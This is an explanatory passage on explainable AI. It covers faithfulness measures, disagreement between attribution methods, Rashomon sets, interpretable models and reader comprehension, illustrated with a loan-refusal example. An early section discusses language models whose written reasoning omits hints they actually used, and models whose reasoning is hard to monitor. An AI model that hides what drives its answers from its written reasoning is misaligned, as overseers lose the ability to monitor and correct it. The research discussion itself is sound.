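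*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run proves little. Small changes to a prompt can also have unexpected effects, and the paper cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" can reduce accuracy. These problems are a better reason to repeat each test and include a control than to give up on testing. A control could involve adding an irrelevant note to the application and recording how often the answer changes. If irrelevant wording changes a model's decisions, the lender needs to know, whatever the explanation says.

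### Does written reasoning say more when the task needs it?

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these tests are too easy, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in the written steps. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write them down, so they should carry real information. Young attributes a related argument to Baker and colleagues, who say that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't a perfect record, provided it is related to the behaviour observers care about.

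Some evidence supports this. Lanham and colleagues found that models depend on their written steps much more in some tasks than in others. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of written explanation in one test. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how each would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved the predictions, with the range across the three models.

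| Explanation shown to the predictor | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template quoting the most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Language model's rewrite of the computed evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

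Reasoning written before the answer helped far more than an explanation written afterwards. The stiff template that included a whole sentence also did better than the fluent rewrite, so fluency is a poor guide to how informative an explanation is.

But much of the gain from written reasoning must have come from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Reasoning by one of the models, Llama, improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the predictor read in the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and correctly expected the model to give no answer. That information would help predict any competent reader's answer. The experiment also did not vary how much step-by-step work the questions required, so it supports the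 reply only indirectly.

The logic puzzles are a harder case for it. Solving one normally takes several steps, but a helpful hint makes them unnecessary, and DeepSeek-R1 almost never acknowledged such hints. A reader who saw only the finished reasoning could not have told whether the model had needed that reasoning to reach its answer. Newer models may not be easier to read. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

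So the reply holds for part of what a model does, but an official may most need to see another part. If the lender's language model has to add up an applicant's debts across a dozen accounts and compare the total with her income, its decision probably depends on the sums it writes out. An auditor can test this by changing one of the sums and seeing whether the decision changes. But a surname, a postcode or a manager's note can affect the decision without any sums, and the written reasoning can be correct at every step without mentioning it. To detect such an influence, the auditor has to change the surname or remove the note and run the application again.

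## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

An explanation of a large network's decision is hard to test because nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with. The explanation is supposed to show how the network reached its decision, which nobody knows beforehand.

Even when a model is fully known, there may be more than one correct answer to how much a factor counted. In the lender's formula, three figures for the debt-collection account are all correct: 20 points when income is low, 60 when it is high, and 40 as SHAP's average of the two.

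Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. Usually they change the input and check whether the score moves as the explanation implies. They can also plant a cause themselves, so that they know at least part of the right answer. (Randomising a network's weights and slipping hints into a language model's questions, both described earlier, are other indirect tests.)

### Removing the features that an explanation names

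*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, restates eight common measures in a single notation. Each uses a score, s(x), that increases with the model's support for the output being explained. For a refusal, s(x) could be the number of points by which an applicant falls short of 100. It is then 70 for the refused applicant, (0,1,0), and 0 for the approved applicant, (1,1,1). Removing a feature means giving it the approved applicant's value.

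If an explanation names a set of features R, two measures test whether it named the right ones:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons should weaken support for the output. It should score low on sufficiency, despite the measure's name, because the real reasons should support the output by themselves.

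The letter that blames only the debt-collection account has a comprehensiveness of 20, because the applicant still has 50 of her 70 points with the account removed. Its sufficiency is 10, because she has 60 points with only the account kept and her income raised above the cut-off. The letter is right if it means that the account was enough to get her refused, since the lender would refuse her even with the higher income, but wrong if it means that she would have got the loan without the account. Naming both income and debt collection gives the best possible results, 70 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

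Both measures depend on how many features R contains. Deletion and insertion curves avoid that choice by testing a whole ranking. A deletion curve records the score as the tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the second, and so on. An insertion curve starts from a reference case, or from a blurred copy of a photograph, and restores the features in the same order. If Sₖ is the set of the k top-ranked features, the usual summaries are

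Deletion area = average over k of s(x without Sₖ)

Insertion area = average over k of s(x with only Sₖ)

A lower deletion area and a higher insertion area indicate a more faithful explanation. For the refused applicant, the deletion curve runs 70, 50, 0 if debt collection is removed first and 70, 60, 0 if income is, so the first order is slightly better. The curves don't depend on the sizes of the weights, so an explanation that gives debt collection 40 points and income 30 has the same curve as one that gives them 20 and 10.

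These four measures rest on the assumption that the model's response to an altered input shows how it used the original. But a sentence with half its words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared two ways of removing words from texts given to a small language model. A random choice of words explains nothing, yet its comprehensiveness rose from 0.20 when the words were deleted to 0.30 when a placeholder filled each gap, while the figures for the real explanation methods fell.

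One remedy, called ROAR, also removes the features from the training data and retrains the model. The altered inputs then resemble the data used for training, but the test evaluates the retrained model, not the one that made the decision.

### Predicting how the score would change

When an explanation gives numbers, a tester can check them as predictions. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

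Infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a change to the input and φ is the list of weights. The product φ·I is the score change predicted from the weights, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower values are better. The formula assumes that readers will add up the weights to work out what a change would do. Someone must also choose which changes to try, and in the loan example that choice determines the result.

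Let S be the SHAP explanation, in which debt collection (C) accounts for 40 points and income (A) for 30. Let L be LIME's narrowest fit, in which debt collection accounts for 20 points and income for 10. This comparison leaves out card use.

| Change to the application | Actual gain | Gain predicted by S | Gain predicted by L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debt record | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Raise income above the cut-off | 10 | 30 | 10 |
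| Do both | 70 | 70 | 30 |

If the test uses only the two single changes, S has a mean squared error of 400 and L has 0, so L is more faithful. If it uses all three changes, S has about 267 and L about 533, so S is more faithful. The ranking switches once the double change gets more than a fifth of the total weight.

The ranking reverses again when we test whether each explanation predicts the right decision, instead of the right number of points. S gives the applicant 70 if she clears her debt record and 60 if she raises her income, so it wrongly predicts that either change alone would get her the loan. L gives her 50 for the first change, 40 for the second and 60 for both, which leads to the right decision every time. It does so by luck, since 60 is exactly the cut-off and her true score after both changes would be 100.

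Using a correlation instead of squared errors doesn't settle whether L or S is more faithful. Faithfulness correlation is calculated across all sets of features of a given size, between the total weight the explanation gives each set and the change in the model's score when the tester replaces the whole set. L has the higher correlation with sets of one feature (1.00, against 0.96 for S), but S has the higher correlation with sets of two (0.996, against 0.93 for L).

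Infidelity also depends on the units of the score, which can mislead readers. If the lender's scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, S's infidelity would be 0.03 instead of 267. The smaller number looks excellent, but it describes the same explanation, which is wrong by 20 points on the 100-point scale about each single change.

### Why a better measure would not settle it

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another about a single output. Their example is a model with four yes/no features and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three lists of weights, using each list's two largest weights as R.

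| Weights of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list scores best on one measure. The weights 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they score worst on the other two measures because the features interact. The two features this list ranks highest produce only 1 of the 20 points when the other two are removed.

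An invented model can prove that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives one sign that they aren't rare. It reports that two faithfulness tests of written explanations disagreed on 48% of cases in one dataset, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between measures arises because they test different claims, rather than because some measures are better than others. A list of features can mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A list of weights can be a set of predictions, a ranking, or just a way of picking out the top few features. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't specify which of these it claims, so each measure depends on its own interpretation. Each measure also determines which altered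 cases matter and how to combine the results.

Their argument covers attributions and selected features, but not counterfactuals. Some disagreement surely comes from bad measurement, as with Delaunay's placeholder, and they accept that the choice of how to remove a feature can be a matter of technique or of what is being measured. But no improvement in technique would show the refused applicant whether "because of a debt-collection account" meant "enough to refuse you" or "the only thing in your way".

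They advise choosing the measure that suits the explanation's use and publishing the choice with its justification. The justification can be based on the form of the explanation, the rules it has to satisfy, or its purpose. They try this on US credit-refusal notices, using a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that identifies the factors with the largest Shapley shares.

All three grounds support using an approved applicant as the reference case, preferably one close to the cut-off. One of the methods in the official commentary uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank researchers' illustration instead uses a profile with a favourable value (the 75th percentile) for every factor.

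Factors that interact are harder to score. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 units equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But if the card-use entry is wrong, correcting it alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either named factor, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

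Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work. When either of two faults triggers the same penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. The invented lender's 40-point bonus works like this, which is why L misses it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should rank such reasons, which is a gap in their advice because a lender still has to put something on the notice.

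### Five methods on small decision models

Delaunay shows how much the choice of measure matters in practice. The audit covers language models that output no text, only a probability for each option on a fixed list, which companies use for jobs such as sorting messages. It compares five ways of ranking the words in a text:

- Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability.
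- LIME fits its usual surrogate.
- Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from the probabilities.
- Log-odds SHAP does the same after converting the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that still shows differences between values such as 0.95 and 0.99.
- A random order serves as a control.

These are results for the smallest of the models, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

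| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Log-odds SHAP | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

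Every real method beats the random order on every measure, so the measures can at least be used to detect a worthless explanation. But the best method depends on the measure. Among the real methods, leave-one-out has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area, and log-odds SHAP has the reverse, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either as the most faithful.

Delaunay also planted known causes. The models received routine medical notes, with a hidden rule to classify a note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The smallest model followed the rule in just 34% of tests, compared with 88% to 97% for the larger ones. A planted cause is the right explanation only if the model used it, so the analysis kept only the cases where a model had followed the rule. The table gives the share of code words that each method ranked at the top, with 22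 to 28 cases in each row.

| Hidden rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Log-odds SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two words are needed | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Leave-one-out fails when any one of several words is enough to trigger the rule, because deleting one leaves the others and the probability barely changes. It would fail on the refused applicant's decision for the same reason. Removing only her low income or only her debt-collection account changes nothing, so each would get a weight of zero.

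Even a perfect result in this table would not show her whether either of two equally important words was enough on its own or the model needed both, because Shapley's rule splits the credit evenly in both cases. An applicant with two problems therefore couldn't tell whether they had to fix one or both. Delaunay could usually tell the rules apart by measuring pairs of words. When any one of three code words was enough, this method identified the full rule in 89% of cases using log-odds, compared with 57% using plain probabilities.

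The ranking of methods also depends on what the researcher plants in the text. In another set of invented medical notes, with one or two sentences describing a real emergency sign, leave-one-out did better than SHAP. About 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from those sentences, compared with 48% for SHAP and 33% for a random order. All these notes came from templates, so the percentages may not hold for notes that doctors write.

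### When explanation methods agree with each other

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) gives auditors who lack ground truth a reason to be cautious about trusting a result because several methods agree on it. The study examined GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, as it processed sentences from film reviews. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the activity in one of the model's layers into 32,768 features, which are patterns inside the model and not facts about a case. Xie and Al-Moubayed then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive reviews from negative ones using these features, and applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to the probe.

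To find out which features mattered, researchers changed each one inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the 116 features tested with a neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The correlations for the direction of the effect were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

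This doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe, because Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately explained the probe but measured the effects in GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. They also tried a simpler, linear probe, for which SHAP's values are exact. The correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.26. An exact explanation of a stand-in model can therefore be a poor guide to the model people care about. The same problem arises whenever a firm explains a simplified copy of its system.

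Among features active in a sentence, SHAP values averaged over many sentences were better than values for single sentences at ranking the size of the effects (0.37 against 0.08), but worse on their direction (−0.44 against 0.09). An average could therefore be useful to a regulator who wants to know which factors matter across a whole system, but could mislead an applicant who wants to know whether something counted for or against her.

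In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is guesswork. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, it scored 0.52. GPT-2 had responded to the deletion in the expected direction in 77% of cases, so there was an effect to find. The researchers suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, each too little to detect. These results come from one model and one task, and many of the study's correlations were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even so, the results are enough to show that agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness.

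### What to ask when a seller calls an explanation faithful

"Faithful" is an incomplete claim until the seller says what was tested. A buyer or auditor doesn't need the mathematics to ask for the rest:

- Which model and which output did you test? The answer should be the system in use, not a simplified copy, and should say whether the test covered scores or decisions.
- What is the reader supposed to conclude? The stated reasons may have been enough for the decision, or changing them may reverse it, or the weights may predict the size of a change. Each claim needs its own test.
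- Which changes did you try, and what did you put in place of the removed values? If you tried only one change at a time, the result says little about people with two problems.
- How would a random explanation have scored on the same test? Without that figure, and the units, 0.03 or 0.66 means nothing.
- Which other measures did you run, and did any of them rank the methods differently?
- Have you planted a known cause, including cases with several sufficient reasons, and did the explanation find all of them?

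For refusal letters, a useful answer might be: "We took 1,000 refused applications and changed only the factors named in each letter, giving them the values of an applicant just above the cut-off. The model then approved 93% of the applications, compared with 20% when we changed the same number of randomly chosen factors." These figures are invented, but a lender that can run its own model could produce real ones. The application whose letter blamed only the debt-collection account would be among those still refused.

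## Why do methods give different reasons for the same decision?

A lender that runs several explanation methods on one loan refusal will often get different reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They asked data scientists what counts as a disagreement, measured how much the explanations from popular methods differ, and had people choose between conflicting explanations.

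### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw weights across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

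The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of each explanation and give the share that appear in both lists, in both at the same position, in both with the same sign, or in both with the same position and sign. For example, if one method's top three are debt collection, income and card use, and another's are income, debt collection and loan amount, the lists share two of three features, but neither is at the same position in both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse), and the other is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

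They then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for several defendants. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

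Another 25 people, about half of them from universities, saw pairs of explanations for the defendants and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and one of the gradient methods 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%). None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful, and choosing by intuition means choosing the explanation that seems most plausible. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper counts the first two groups, 12 people in all, as the 86% who resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all.

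The study left the causes of disagreement to later research. There are three, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Methods that answer different questions

The refused applicant from the earlier sections has low card use (B) but lacks both an income above the cut-off (A) and a clean debt record (C). Three standard methods give her these weights:

| Method | Question it answers here | A | B | C |
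|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast would her score rise if this feature increased slightly? | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Gradient × input | What do her present values add, compared with someone who has none of the three? | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| SHAP | What separates her from an approved applicant who has all three? | −30 | 0 | −40 |

The last two rows rank the features in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.87. More computing power would not reduce this disagreement, because every number is exact.

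Krishna and colleagues' results on the defendant data fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, while the second multiplies that sensitivity by the size of the feature's value or change to estimate the feature's contribution.

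Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two such explanations is correct. An organisation can avoid this kind of conflict by deciding what it wants to know, including the reference case, before it runs any explanation method. Agreement between two methods is not independent confirmation if both are designed to calculate the same quantity, as Kernel SHAP and the exact Shapley calculation are.

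*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This could spare analysts some confusion, but it produces a different model, and the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

### Unstable estimates

LIME's random sampling can make its weights differ between runs, and Kernel SHAP has the same problem when there are too many features to try every combination. Taking more samples reduces this sampling error. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same weights every time, but doesn't make them more accurate.

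Little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured can have come from this source. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and they calculated the SHAP values exactly for the defendants' seven features.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared how much the weight for age changed when people's ages were grouped into bands with how much it changed when the method was rerun on the same data. Banding had the larger effect in all six tests with SHAP but in only two with LIME, which was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. An analyst who sees two LIME explanations differ should therefore rerun each of them before looking for a reason.

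Taking more samples would not remove the shift in SHAP's weights, because the way age was recorded in the data had changed. In between 45% and 94% of cases, the SHAP weights changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. A lender that groups ages into bands for convenience may change the reasons it gives without changing many decisions.

A method that is stable on one model may also be unstable on another. *Position* (2026) argues that stability depends on both the method and the model. It cites a study of medical images in which one heatmap method gave the most repeatable maps with one network but performed differently with another.

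### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achieved:

Rashomon set = all models M with L(M) ≤ L(M\*) + ε

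Here L is the error, M\* is the best model and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose the lender had used this formula instead of its own, with the same cut-off of 60:

Score = 10 + 40A + 30C

This model scores everyone with both A and C at 80 and everyone else at 50 or less, so it approves the same applicants as the first model. But compared with an approved applicant, the refused applicant's SHAP weights are −40 for income and −30 for debt collection. The main reason for her refusal has changed from debt collection to income, although each explanation is faithful to its own model. In this case the lender could avoid the conflict by explaining the decision instead of the score, because A and C would then each have a weight of one half under both models.

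That remedy fails if two models agree only about past applicants. Suppose every past applicant with an income above the cut-off also had a permanent job, and nobody else did. A model that used job status instead of income would have made all the same decisions, but the two models would disagree about a new applicant with an income above the cut-off and a temporary contract. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found a similar divergence in systems that make a series of decisions. The systems behaved identically despite having different attributions, but behaved differently when conditions changed.

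*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and most of the disagreement was between types, such as decision trees and linear formulas. In one example, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The 0.5 threshold is a choice. The models also had to agree only on the predicted class, so their underlying scores may have differed, as those of the two loan formulas do.

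Even models of the same type can rank overlapping features differently. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, chance can determine which one the model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the importance ranking in 68% of 77 public datasets. It proves that no ranking of such features can reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining and also avoid ties. It recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the evidence doesn't favour either feature. However, the average describes all of those models together rather than the one that refused the applicant. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it covers importance across a whole dataset, not single refusals.

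This kind of disagreement isn't always a fault. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that if two models reach the same prediction in different ways, good explanations should show the difference. A lender that chooses one model and explains it faithfully still can't honestly tell the applicant that the data allowed no other reason for the decision.

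### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use a feature's weight in an explanation to predict what the model would do if that feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that with SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, these predictions can be no better than guessing.

Suppose two models use only income. Both give 30 points to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 100 to a reference case who earns £60,000, so SHAP gives income a weight of −70 in both. The score rises steadily between the two incomes in the first model, but in the second it falls to 20 at £35,000 and then climbs to 100. A pay rise of £5,000 would gain the applicant nearly 12 points under the first model and lose her 10 under the second, and she cannot tell from the explanation which model she faces.

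The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its weights add up to the gap from the reference case. It is also linear, so if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's weight depends only on its own effect.
- The feature can take many values near the applicant's own, and the reference data include values further away.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant and to bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear formulas do not.
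- The user draws the conclusion from the weights alone.

Consider any rule for reading the weights that is supposed to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity and sensitivity are the rule's success rates on the two kinds of behaviour, each calculated for the model where the rule does worst. Their sum is at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves.

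This means an applicant can't rely on the weights to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, and an auditor can't treat a weight of zero as proof that the model ignores that feature. The weights still correctly divide the gap between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference case among the features. For very small changes to a feature, the plain gradient reliably shows how the output will change.

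Two other papers misstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that methods must disagree with each other, whereas it concerns what a single explanation can reveal.

A worst-case theorem might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether the weights showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but no method did well on images.

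They suggest instead running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant needs far fewer runs, because it can vary that one number and compare the scores.

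### Whoever chooses the method can choose the reason

The lender could write several true letters to the refused applicant. One could lead with her debt-collection account. If the lender switched to the second formula, another could lead with her income. A third could mention only that her low card use had raised her score. She would see only one letter and have no way of knowing that the others were possible.

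The same freedom can make an unfair model look fair. The removals firm described earlier, whose model would never recommend a woman, could publish the chart in which sex hardly counts without miscalculating or lying. Researchers have also shown that popular explanation methods can be deliberately manipulated to make a discriminatory model appear fair, a practice they call fairwashing.

An analyst can select a favorable explanation without bad intent. In Krishna and colleagues' study, people chose the explanation that felt right about a third of the time. For an analyst who believes the company's model is fair, that will probably be the explanation that gives sex a low weight.

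An organisation can limit its freedom to choose between explanations by fixing the method, the reference case and the number of samples before it sees any results. An outside auditor who can run the model can do a stronger check by changing the sex on a set of applications and counting how many decisions change. The result doesn't depend on which attribution method the organisation prefers.

### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models instead?

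Some researchers, the best-known being the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop explaining complex models and use simple ones. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) presents her argument that post-hoc explanations only estimate what a complex model does, and that simple models need not be less accurate. The Rashomon effect supports her argument, because if many models perform about equally well, a developer can search among them for one that people can follow. With a co-author, Rudin proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions "unless no interpretable model can be constructed that achieves the same level of accuracy".

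Krishna and colleagues had to train four models on the same data before explaining them, so their study also provides evidence on accuracy. The simplest model is logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight.

| Model | Accuracy, defendants | Accuracy, loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
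| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simple model was at least as accurate as the neural network on both datasets. However, the loan test covered only 200 applicants, so a difference of one percentage point is two people. For the defendants, the "correct" answer was another program's risk rating, not whether they reoffended. The tests also didn't include photographs or free text, where a short formula would not be expected to match a neural network. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* acknowledges that there may be a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in some situations.

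In a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Witzel and colleagues complain that policy rarely distinguishes between models people can follow and models that need a post-hoc explanation, which they call a "guestimate". They want policy makers to define "no-go" zones for post-hoc methods based on the use and its impact, and to consider mandatory standards and audits where the stakes are high. In law enforcement, finance and health care, they would allow such explanations only as a last resort, if at all.

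They also admit that a formula with 50 or 100 terms is impossible to grasp, however simple its structure. Their technique picks out a few important features, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. They are all executives of PolyML, the company behind the technique, and their claim that an interpretable model is now always possible rests on one case study. Knowing which features a model uses also doesn't show how it uses them. The lender's formula has only three features, but a list of their names would not tell the applicant that she needs both A and C.

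A simple formula can't replace a language model, so the AI company Guide Labs tried to build an explanation into the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Its training data are labelled using a library of over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its next words, a layer splits its internal state into contributions from these concepts and an unlabelled remainder. Together, these contributions add up exactly to the score for each word. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

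The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In its experiments, the loss in performance from interpretability stayed small and fixed as models grew. This weakens the assumption that interpretability must greatly reduce a language model's ability, though outsiders still need to confirm the results, which may not hold for the largest models. The exact sum also covers only the last step. Before that, an ordinary network identifies which concepts are present, and nobody can read how it does so.

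Defenders of post-hoc methods question whether an explanation has to reproduce the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer critics who fault these methods for only approximating that reasoning. According to the journal version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an approximation can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, improve the accuracy they and the system achieve together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test for these benefits, and a faithful explanation could fail to provide them.

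Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* treats an explanation as truthful even if it leaves out details, provided those details would not change where someone should intervene. By this test, the refused applicant's letter can leave out her card use but not her income.

The case for interpretable models is strongest where the data are tabular and a simple model performs as well as a complex one, as in much of lending. In those cases, the lender should have to show how much accuracy a complex model adds. Where no simple model works, the options are to accept an imperfect explanation, test the model's behaviour directly, or not automate the decision.

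Some objections to post-hoc methods also apply to interpretable models. At the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Boris Babic argued that post-hoc rationales cannot help people understand a system because they are not unique. But the two loan formulas are both simple enough to read and make the same decisions, even though one gives more weight to income and the other to debt collection. Still, if the lender publishes either formula, the applicant can work out that she needs both enough income and no debt in collection.

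## What do non-experts understand from each format?

A faithful explanation can still give readers a false idea of the decision. Testing readers is the only way to find out whether it does, but *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 22% of explanation tools come with a user study that measures comprehension.

### How researchers test comprehension

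Suppose the refused applicant gets the letter that lists every rule: "You need an income above the cut-off and 24 months without a debt-collection account, and you have neither." Researchers could test her understanding with three kinds of question:

- A factual question checks whether she can find information in the letter, such as how long her record has to be free of debt-collection accounts.
- Forward simulation asks her to predict another decision. If an applicant has an income above the cut-off but also a recent debt-collection account, she should predict a refusal.
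- An unanswerable question asks about something the letter leaves out, such as whether her income or her debt-collection account lowered her score more. The right answer is that she can't tell.

Many studies instead ask people to rate how well they understood. Ratings are quick to collect, but they measure people's sense of having understood. Among Kaufman and colleagues' participants, the correlation between self-rated and tested comprehension was only 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about a ninth of the variation in test scores.

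Tests have weaknesses too. Many people would guess, without reading a letter, that a lender refuses applicants with recent debts, so they may score well in forward simulation with little help from the explanation. The choice of questions can also favour one format over another, which matters greatly in the comparisons below.

### Appearance and content

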